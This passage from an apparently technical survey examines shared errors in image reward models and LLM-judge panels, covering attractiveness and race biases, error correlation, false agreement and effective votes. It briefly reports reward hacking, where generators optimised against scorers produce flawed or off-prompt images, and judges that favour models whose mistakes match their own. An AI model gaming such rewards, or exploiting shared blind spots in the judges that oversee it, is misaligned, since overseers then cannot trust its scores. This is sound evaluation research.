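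The accuracies run from 39% to 68%, and a scorer that gave every image the same score would get 50%. Accuracy can therefore be higher than the share of pairs in which a scorer preferred the clean image. ORM preferred the clean image in only 19% of pairs and the detector in 23%, because both usually gave the two images the same score. When their scores differed, both preferred the clean image about three-quarters of the time, as did UnifiedReward. Ties are to be expected from a detector, because a chair with a twisted leg still counts as a chair.

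HPSv2 never tied, and it got 108 of the 202 pairs right. That is within the range of chance, since guessing would give 101 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. LAION-Aesthetics and MANIQA did worse than chance would explain, perhaps because the flawed images were more attractive in other respects. ImageReward did clearly better than chance, so the weakness is widespread but not complete. A scorer that Hong and colleagues built to detect artefacts reached 80%, which shows that the images contain information a scorer can use to detect the flaws.

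Ignoring a flaw counts as a shared error even if the scorers have no common taste. Suppose that target quality is the sum of structural soundness a and everything else b, so that q = a + b. A scorer that ignores structure measures only b, plus its own error u. Its score is

s = b + u = q − a + u,

which makes the shared error c equal to −a. When the structure is bad, a is low and every such scorer overrates the image.

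It is less clear that training with these rewards made the structure worse. Hong and colleagues' artefact detector showed no meaningful improvement in any of the runs, as one would expect if the rewards were insensitive to artefacts. On a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, images from the smaller version of Janus-Pro became more realistic under all four rewards. The larger version's images became less realistic under HPSv2 and the detector, but more realistic under the other two rewards. Some of the artefacts may be the generator's own mistakes, which none of the rewards trained it to correct.

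*DiT-Reward* (2026) compared two scorers that had learned from the same preference data but started from different base models. They pushed a generator towards different styles, but visible reward hacking began at a similar stage of training in both runs, with stiff, front-facing figures and a build-up of invented details.

### Attractive faces

The evidence that scorers can inherit a shared error from human raters is also better for images than for text. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) looked for the same bias in people and in the scorers that learn from them.

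In their user study, 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. One version of the instructions asked participants to rank the faces by image fidelity, and the other by aesthetic preference. Participants then rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

The main analysis used only the two photographs in each set. Since both were real, neither should have looked more poorly generated than the other. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The bias was stronger when they were judging aesthetics (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

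To test the scorers, the researchers took 100 photographs of faces and used an image-editing model to change 40 labelled attributes, such as "young", "wearing lipstick" and "attractive", one at a time. They made four edits of random strength per attribute for each photograph, which gave 16,000 images. Each scorer rated the images with the caption "a photo of a face", and the researchers correlated the ratings with edit strength.

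| Scorer | Strongest correlate | Correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | attractive | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | attractive | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | attractive | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MPS | attractive, level with pointy nose | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | narrow eyes | −0.39 | 0.30 |
| LAION-Aesthetics (control) | blond hair | 0.37 | not in the top five |
| CLIP (control) | heavy makeup | −0.33 | not in the top five |

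Attractiveness was the strongest correlate of the scores from four of the five preference models. The two controls did not learn from comparisons between generated images, and neither showed this pattern.

CLIP is a useful control because PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1, an updated release of HPSv2, are all fine-tuned versions of it and could have inherited a bias from it. CLIP did not favour attractive faces in this way, but HPSv3, which has a different base model, did. A common base model therefore cannot explain the pattern. All four scorers were, however, trained on human choices, and the user study found the same bias in people.

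ImageReward fits this explanation too. Its annotators ranked images by how well they matched the prompt, by fidelity and by harmlessness, whereas PickScore was trained on clicks from users who chose the image they personally preferred. In the user study, asking about fidelity also weakened the bias. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each face, ImageReward's preference for attractive faces disappeared, while the other four scorers' preference only weakened. However, ImageReward is only one scorer, and it also has a different base model.

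The argument has some gaps. Wu and colleagues note that LAION-Aesthetics also learned from human ratings of images, though not from comparisons, so it is an imperfect control. The two HPS models share prompts, so they are not fully separate cases. The training images could also have contributed. For example, if better generators happened to produce more attractive faces, a scorer could learn to reward attractiveness even if the raters were fair.

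The edits may also have changed more than one attribute at once. Mannering and colleagues therefore repeated the test on unedited photographs with HPSv3, which was trained on both real and generated images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two datasets. Attractiveness thus accounts for about 12% of the variance in the scores, so the bias is real, but HPSv3 also responds to many other things.

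In the paper's most striking example, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored a visibly flawed face above one without obvious artefacts. Stable Diffusion v1.5, a model from 2022, generated the flawed face, which had misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and overly smooth skin. GPT-Image-2, a much stronger model from 2026, generated the other. Stable Diffusion was prompted to draw an attractive face, but GPT-Image-2 was given a blurred copy of that face and instructed to make it unattractive. The scorers rated both images against the neutral caption "a photo of a face". The pair shows that attractiveness can outweigh visible flaws in four scorers at once, but it is a single selected example and does not compare the two generators fairly.

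The same bias can affect leaderboards. Many of them use Elo ratings, a chess system that turns wins and losses into points. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate 10,000 tournaments, treating the photographs and the generated faces as two competing models. When the generated faces were more attractive by 34 points out of 100, they finished 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the photographs were more attractive by 10 points, they finished 12 Elo points ahead, a win rate of just under 52%. The researchers picked the faces to differ in attractiveness, so the simulation shows how this bias could distort a leaderboard but doesn't measure how much it distorts any existing one.

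Developers also train new scorers on leaderboard votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines PickScore with a new preference model trained on around 5 million Arena leaderboard votes covering more than 100 image generators. The developers removed careless voters, but this would not remove a preference that most careful voters share. They also added a penalty for reward hacking they had observed, so they did not rely on the two preference models to correct each other.

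### Prompts that ask for something unattractive

A scorer's bias toward attractive images becomes an obvious error when the user has asked for something else. Mannering and colleagues gave image generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and applied ReNO, a method that raises an image's score by adjusting the random noise it starts from, without changing the generator. With HPSv2.1 as the scorer, the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by a separate model. The score is supposed to reflect how well an image fits its prompt, but it rose as the images stopped fitting the prompt.

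*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem beyond faces. A language model rewrote 300 ordinary image descriptions to ask for features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. Generators then made one image from each original description and one from each rewrite. The scorers had to pick which of the two images better fit the rewritten description. The correct answers came from a large vision-language model whose judgements agreed closely with people's.

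| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

All six preference models did worse than plain CLIP and BLIP, the base models for five of them. The prompts were therefore not too complicated for the base models, and preference training seems to have caused the loss. The size of the error varied widely. PickScore did as well as GPT-5, which Guo and colleagues included for comparison, while HPSv3 picked the wrong image more than half the time.

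HPSv3 is also the most accurate of these scorers on ordinary preferences. Ma and colleagues kept an annotated pair for training only if annotator agreement was above 95%, and the annotators had first passed a test against the choices of professional artists. Guo and colleagues argue that the agreement filter discards the disagreements that would reveal unconventional tastes. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they did not test it by training a version of HPSv3 without the filter.

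The results were similar for photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 deliberately unpolished photographs, with features such as motion blur or film grain, and generated a clean image of the same subject for each. Even when the prompt asked for the unpolished style, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. In a simpler example from *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), the prompt asked for a black-and-white picture and HPSv3 gave a higher score to one in colour. When the researchers tuned a generator's settings to raise its HPSv3 scores, its images usually won more comparisons judged by HPSv3 and fewer judged by Google's Gemini model.

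Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the scorers work as intended, by finding images that most people like. But favoring generally pleasant images becomes a shared error when the goal is to match what a particular user asked for.

### Race and gender

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used ReNO to raise images' scores, and checked whether this changed the people in them. They started with images of people of a known race and gender and used prompts that mentioned neither, such as "a photo of a doctor". If the scorer were a neutral measure of quality, raising the score should improve the picture without changing the person's race or gender.

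With HPSv2 as the scorer, 89% of the people who were not White at the start appeared White at the end, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. White people almost always stayed White. The large difference between scorers suggests that the generators were not simply returning to the kind of person they draw by default. When the researchers minimised the scores instead, people of other races were more likely to keep their appearance.

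A second test used unaltered sets of matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, although details such as earrings sometimes changed too. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the caption was an insult such as "dishonest". PickScore showed a weaker form of the same tendency. Scores also followed occupational stereotypes, with men scoring higher as members of mostly male professions and women as members of mostly female ones.

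Other effects depended more on the scorer. Optimising for PickScore sexualised people the most, raising the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Optimising for ImageReward turned women into men in more than 39% of cases, and optimising for CLIP did so in more than 26%. HPSv2.1 did the reverse in Mannering and colleagues' experiments with portraits, where 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. This contrast may come partly from the prompts, which asked for people at work in one study and for faces in the other.

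The cause is harder to identify here than it was for attractiveness. CLIP showed some of the drift towards White faces without any preference training, so part of the bias may come from pretraining. HPSv2 drifted much further than CLIP, which suggests that preference training added to the bias. HPSv2 and ImageReward behaved alike, perhaps because both used prompts from DiffusionDB and PickScore did not, but nobody has tested this. Abdel Magid and colleagues also used CLIP to classify race and gender, which weakens the measurements because CLIP is both one of the scorers under test and the base of others.

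### Opposite tastes in colour and brightness

Some biases point in different directions in different scorers. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of an image. For each task, they generated 16 versions, had a scorer pick the best and the worst, and trained the inpainting model to prefer the best to the worst. They did this with nine scorers and two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

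HPSv2 led to bright, detailed images with vivid colours, and PickScore to dim, simple ones with muted colours. The harm from each bias depended on the model. BrushNet's images were already vivid, so HPSv2 made them garish and PickScore toned them down. FLUX.1 Fill tended to produce plain images, and HPSv2 improved those. Shen and colleagues also built an ensemble that ranked the versions by their average position across all nine scorers. GPT-4 graded the results out of 100 on the BrushBench benchmark.

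| Scorer that chose the training pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Ensemble of nine | 82.2 | 84.6 |

The ensemble came close to the better of the two scorers for each model, so a developer would not have needed to know in advance which scorer suited the model. The gains for FLUX.1 Fill are small, given that training on randomly chosen pairs moved its grade by 0.4 points. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a newer version of the study, also reports these opposite biases and the benefit of combining scorers.

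The description of PickScore's preferences is based on looking at example images, and it does not always hold. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select the best image over several rounds of generation, the colours became oversaturated. HPSv2's bias toward vivid colours is better supported, because Hong and colleagues found it with a different generator and training method.

Even scorers with opposite preferences can share an error. As Shen and colleagues trained on more pairs chosen by HPSv2, or let it choose from more versions, the results scored higher on HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and LAION-Aesthetics, but GPT-4's grades eventually fell. They suspect that the four scorers share a bias. The error could instead be GPT-4's, but GPT-4 matched volunteers' choices in 86% of 500 test pairs, compared with 77–82% for the four scorers.

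The studies show that whether scorers share a flaw depends on the flaw as well as on the scorers. In a panel of HPSv2 and PickScore, the two scorers' colour preferences can offset each other, at least in inpainting, but both favour attractive faces and neither is known to detect broken structure reliably. Adding ImageReward would weaken the panel's preference for attractive faces and add some sensitivity to artefacts, but it would also strengthen the drift towards White faces that HPSv2 already has. Replacing HPSv2 with HPSv3 would introduce a different base model and improve accuracy on ordinary images, but the bias against deliberately unattractive images would be stronger.

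## Measuring how many independent opinions a panel holds

HPSv2 and PickScore give high scores to the same kinds of faces but not to the same colours, so a list of known flaws does not show how often a panel's scorers make the same mistakes overall. Researchers estimate this by checking scorers against an answer key or human labels and counting how often they are wrong on the same items. Most of this work concerns language models that choose an answer or a verdict, including LLM judges. Only part of it applies directly to reward models, which give continuous scores.

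### Agreement on wrong answers

How often two scorers agree depends heavily on how accurate they are. Suppose two scorers each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Two scorers that guess at random also make unrelated mistakes, but they will agree on only 50% of the questions.

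An older measure called error consistency corrects for this. If a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies, the overlap expected by chance is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and the measure is

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

If the two accurate judges agreed on 90% of the questions, the result would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A result of zero means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

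Error consistency records only whether each answer is right, so on multiple-choice questions it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA, which counts only matching answers. CAPA also uses the probability a model gives to each option, so a model that is split 51 to 49 counts differently from one that is almost certain.

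*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. It covers 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm and 349 on another run by the company Hugging Face. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

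Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. Tieman and Markou used a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). For each pair of models, they used the other models' wrong answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match.

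Tieman and Markou also found that pairs of models that write more differently share fewer wrong answers. They measured this difference across 38 models by testing how well their replies to open-ended prompts compress together. The relationship was modest but held on all ten benchmarks. Five-model panels chosen for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than panels of similar ability.

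Kim and colleagues tested which features of a pair of models predict matching errors. The match rate was 2 percentage points higher on Helm and 7 points higher on Hugging Face when the models shared a developer, and 8 points higher on Hugging Face when they shared an architecture. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the match rate was about 13 points higher on Helm and 5 points higher on Hugging Face.

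Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Errors in the answer key could explain some of it, because accurate models would all give the correct answer to a mislabelled question and all be marked wrong.

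Similar mistakes directly affect grading. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each developer, instead of the answer key, to grade the other models on Helm. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers without an answer key. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A judge can therefore still favour a model from a different family if the two make similar mistakes.

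### How often two scorers are wrong together

If two judges wrongly accept or reject the same claim, their verdicts always match, because only one wrong verdict is possible. Pairs of judges differ in how often this happens. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim, and express its rate in terms of each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors.

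Let E₁ be 1 when the first scorer is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. Their averages are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both scorers are wrong, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is FA − p₁p₂. It also equals their correlation r times their standard deviations, which are √[p₁(1 − p₁)] and √[p₂(1 − p₂)]. Therefore

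FA = p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two scorers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 1% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are both wrong on 3.7% of items (0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09).

On yes-or-no questions, the correlation also makes the scorers agree more often.

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Share of agreements that are wrong |
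|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 1.0% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 83.7% | 3.7% | 87.4% | 4.2% |

The pair with correlated errors agrees more often, but its agreement is less reliable. That agreement is still more reliable than the judgment of a single scorer, which is wrong 10% of the time.

Both scorers can be wrong only when the better one is wrong, so the rate of false agreement cannot exceed the smaller of their error rates, p₁ and p₂. If one scorer is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, false agreement is 0.5% when their errors are independent and reaches its maximum of 5% when the less accurate scorer makes every mistake the better one makes. The error correlation at that maximum is only 0.69, so a correlation well below 1 can still mean that all of the better scorer's errors are shared.

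The formula also shows that false agreement can rise even when scorers become less correlated, if one of them is replaced by a less accurate scorer. Suppose two scorers are each wrong 10% of the time, and a developer replaces one with a scorer that is wrong 20% of the time. If the correlation drops from 0.3 to 0.2, false agreement still rises from 3.7% to 4.4%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models on five sets of true and false claims. They compared each model's yes-or-no answers with the output of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If two models give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, their probes' errors might be more independent than the errors in their answers. They also propose a check for shared errors that needs no labels.

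The models accepted too many claims when answering, so the researchers adjusted the thresholds until answers and probes accepted equally many. Both models in a pair then accepted 13.3% of the false claims by their answers and 9.1% by their probes. Almost all of this improvement came from accuracy. The p₁p₂ term, the rate expected if errors were independent, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Fitting the probes to labelled claims made them more accurate but did not make their errors more independent. The error correlation was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes.

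### The effective number of votes

For a larger panel, researchers often convert the average correlation into an effective number of votes. Suppose k scorers have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of their average error is

σ² [1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

The average of m independent scorers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

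When r = 0, each scorer adds a full vote, and when r = 1, the whole panel counts as one vote. If r is positive, m cannot exceed 1/r, no matter how many scorers the panel has.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine LLM judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the most common label. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives

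9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 votes.

To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli simulated panels in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently of the others. The simulation also accounted for people finding some items harder than others. The simulated majority vote was right 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real panel's.

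The result was similar in two other sets of sentence pairs and in RewardBench, where the judges had to pick the better of two answers.

| Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
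| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks and practically tied with it on the main one, but a developer would need labels to identify that judge. Without labels, picking a judge at random would give an average accuracy of 67.5% on the main task, 4.5 points below the panel. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the sampling temperature barely changed the effective number of votes, but asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

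All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and they were right on 90.9% of these. Independent judges with the same error rates would almost never be unanimously wrong, but these nine all got the same 29 items wrong. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel's accuracy was only 63.1% on items where at least one judge dissented.

Some of these errors are debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of those no label had a majority among the 100 people. But ambiguity does not explain the whole effect, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. People's errors also overlap. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from the human labels, and these panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

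### Why a panel with few effective votes can still do well

The effective number of votes describes how much the share of correct votes varies from item to item, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the majority of a very large panel is wrong only on items where each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

Two panels with the same number of effective votes can differ in how often their majority is right. For example, two very large panels whose judges are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with an error correlation of 0.25, both have four effective votes. In the first panel, every judge gets the easier half of the items right and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the others, so the majority is right almost every time. In the second, each judge has a 90% chance of being right on four-fifths of the items and a 40%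 chance on the remaining fifth. The majority gets nearly all of that last fifth wrong, so the panel is no better than a single judge.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) describe a panel at Amazon that did well with few effective votes. Its 21 judges were seven language models, each run with three prompts, and they checked whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as that a laptop stand is silver. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. Yet the majority vote was right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

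This comparison favours the panel, because its own votes helped decide which labels counted as correct. Each product had an original label from the process that generated its description. For 88.9% of products, the majority agreed with that label, so the researchers accepted it without review. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 12.

The researchers estimate from this audit that about 2% of all products have a wrong label that the panel endorsed. Counting those as errors would reduce the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge's accuracy could rise or fall, depending on how often it voted with the majority on those products. The panel therefore probably still leads the best judge, but by less than three points.

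Unanimous votes were also more reliable here than in Kohli's test. The expert found no errors in 100 unanimous cases, although a true error rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in 20. The task may explain the difference, since a product description usually shows whether a stand is silver, while people often disagree about what a sentence implies.

On the Colombian law benchmark, by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a developer without an answer key would not know which one.

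Pairwise correlations also don't show how errors overlap across three or more scorers. Suppose three scorers are each wrong on 10 of 100 items and each pair shares two errors. The pairwise correlations are the same whether the pairs share the same two errors or different ones. If every pair shares the same two, all three scorers are wrong on those items, and the majority is wrong on 2 items. If each pair shares a different two, all three are never wrong on the same item, but the majority is wrong on 6 items.

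Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 models failed the same 5.2% of problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between models predicted only 2.1%. The 5.2% is just 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Chen found a similar gap on harder maths problems and on programming tasks.

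Question format also affects how often every model fails on the same question. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, there were 10 that every model tested got wrong. With only a few options, at least one model in a large group will usually pick the right one by luck. An LLM judge choosing between two answers can also be right by luck, so having at least one correct judge is weak evidence of the panel's ability.

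### Mixing model families

A developer might try to make errors more independent by choosing scorers from different families. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered error correlation but had little effect on false agreement.

| Probe type | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
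| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The two types of probe, mass-mean and logistic, differ in how they fit the classifier. The result was weak partly because two of the five families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without those two models, mixing families reduced false agreement by about one point with the mass-mean probes and not at all with the logistic ones.

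The benefit is small because, by the formula, when both probes are wrong about 21% of the time, lowering the correlation by 0.07 reduces false agreement by only 0.07 × 0.21 × 0.79, or about 1.2 percentage points. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Checking particular pairs on labelled data is therefore more useful than choosing pairs by family.

Developer family was also a weak guide to shared errors among Kohli's judges. Pairs from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 independent votes, slightly fewer than the 2.09 for an average group of seven. The most accurate judges tended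 to fail on the same hard items.

Using different models still helps more than using one model several times. In the e-commerce panel, the error correlation was 0.53 between different prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

Chen found that such gains depend on the panel's members being similarly accurate. On a hard benchmark, majority votes among three models scored 10 points lower on average than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted the strongest. Chen then took six models of similar accuracy and compared votes among three of them with votes among three answers from the best model. The mixed panels scored 2.7 points higher on average. On maths problems, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points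 and not statistically significant.

These results are compatible with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that mixing pretraining runs helps, because reward models from a single run are much more closely related than two models from the same developer usually are. But mixing base models does not help when every model makes the same error about a claim.

### From verdicts to continuous scores

The effective number of votes also applies to reward models. Afrin and Shihab derive the same formula for continuous scores, with the error defined as the difference between a response's score and its quality. In terms of the shared error c and each scorer's own error u, the error correlation is

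r = var c / (var c + var u).

The correlation between scores cannot replace the correlation between their errors. In both hypothetical worlds described earlier, any two scorers' scores correlated at 0.70. But their errors correlated at 0.40 in the world where scores mostly reflected quality and at 0.63 in the one where scores mostly reflected shared error. Nine scorers would be equivalent to 2.1 independent votes in the first world and 1.5 in the second.

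A developer also has to put reward models' scores on a common scale before averaging them or comparing the models' errors. Otherwise the model with the most widely spread scores dominates the average. The developer should compare errors only among answers to the same prompt, so that an offset common to all those answers does not count as a shared error.

Error is also harder to measure, because a response's quality has no answer key. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They rated 450 of the pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.65, which would make the 20 models equivalent to only about 1.5 independent votes.

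That figure probably overstates the shared error. If a person rates a résumé too low, every model that rated it correctly appears too generous. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the measure of quality looks exactly like an error shared by all the scorers. Kohli reduces this problem by using 100 labels per item, but few datasets have that many.

Correlations between verdicts cannot be applied directly to scores either. In Chen's maths test, the models' right-or-wrong results had an average correlation of 0.53. Chen also fitted a model in which each result depends on whether a hidden continuous quantity crosses a threshold, and those quantities had an average correlation of 0.78. If reward models behave similarly, their continuous errors will be more correlated than their verdicts, and the panel will have fewer effective votes than estimated from the verdicts.

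The false agreement formula requires each scorer to be either right or wrong on each item. A developer can apply it to reward models by giving them pairs of responses whose correct order is known and counting an error whenever the worse response scores higher. This test ignores the size of the error, which doesn't affect a majority vote but can change the result when scores are averaged, because one reward model that is wrong by a wide margin can outweigh several that are right by a narrow one.

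All these measures also depend on which outputs the developer tests. An error correlation measured on ordinary responses may underestimate the correlation on responses that best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning selects, because a search for high scores favours outputs that many scorers overrate at once.

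## What averaging removes and what search exploits

Averaging several scorers cancels part of their error and leaves the rest. A short calculation gives the size of each part and a limit on how well an ensemble can resist a search for high scores.

### The variance of an average error

The variance formula behind the effective number of votes takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose J scorers rate the same outputs. Each scorer's error averages zero and has variance v, and any two errors have correlation r, so their covariance is rv. The error of the panel's mean score is the sum of the J errors divided by J. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, and here there are J variances and J(J − 1) covariances. Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

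V = [Jv + J(J − 1)rv] / J² = v[1/J + r(J − 1)/J].

The same quantity can also be written as

V = rv + (1 − r)v/J.

Averaging J scores divides (1 − r)v, the variance of each scorer's own error u, by J. It does not reduce rv, the variance of the shared error c, so for positive r the variance of the average never falls below rv, however large the panel.

With v = 1 and r = 0.4, V is 1 for a single scorer, 0.52 for five and 0.43 for twenty, and it never falls below 0.40. Five scorers therefore achieve four-fifths of the reduction that an unlimited number would. If the five were independent, V would be 0.20. Negative correlations would cancel even more error, but the average correlations measured in panels of judges are clearly positive.

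### Disagreement measures only own error

A natural warning sign is disagreement within the panel. A common measure, D, is the average squared distance between the individual scores and the panel's mean. For scorer j, that distance is

(q + c + u_j) − (q + c + average u) = u_j − average u.

Quality and shared error both cancel out of the disagreement between scorers. The expected disagreement is (1 − r)v(J − 1)/J, and adding it to V, the error variance of the average, gives v. Each scorer's error variance therefore has two parts: one shows up as disagreement and is removed by averaging, and the other stays in the average.

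A panel of scorers can agree closely and still be wrong, as a comparison of two five-scorer panels with v = 1 shows. If r = 0.9, the expected disagreement is only 0.08, but the mean error has a variance of 0.92. If r = 0.1, the expected disagreement is 0.72 and the variance is 0.28. The second panel disagrees nine times as much, but its average is far more accurate. Low disagreement can also mean that all the scorers make small errors, and we can't tell which is the case from the disagreement alone.

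Different zero points also inflate D, as Afrin and Shihab point out, so a developer has to remove the offsets before interpreting the disagreement.

Developers also use disagreement to choose which examples to label or train on, with weak results so far. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing examples by ensemble uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random, and that the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Afrin and Shihab also ran a small trial, training a policy on either high-disagreement or random prompts. The high-disagreement prompts gave better results in all three repetitions, by 0.023 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. Examples that divide the scorers may still be useful for training, but they would not reveal an error that the scorers share.

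### Why scores cannot separate quality from shared error

The formulas for V and D assume that someone knows the errors. A developer usually has only the scores, and as noted earlier, Afrin and Shihab prove that these cannot reveal the shared error. Adding a function h to the quality and subtracting it from every scorer's error changes no score:

(q + h) + (error − h) = q + error.

Correlations, rankings and disagreement therefore stay the same too, but the error of the panel's mean changes by h.

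h can be any function that averages zero over the responses to a prompt, so the scores place no limit on how their shared part is divided between quality and error. If h equals the shared error c, the new account contains no shared error and the scorers agree only because they track quality. If h cancels the variation in quality, all responses are equally good and the scorers agree only because they share an error. Suppose every scorer adds a point for each extra hundred words. Longer answers may really be that much better, or the scorers may share a bias towards length, and no analysis of the scores can show which.

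The proof implies that measuring shared error requires an anchor or an assumption about how the scores arise, but not that the error is large in practice. A method called CARE, for example, assumes that the scores are a mixture of hidden quality and hidden confounding factors. If that assumption is right, CARE can recover the quality without labels.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

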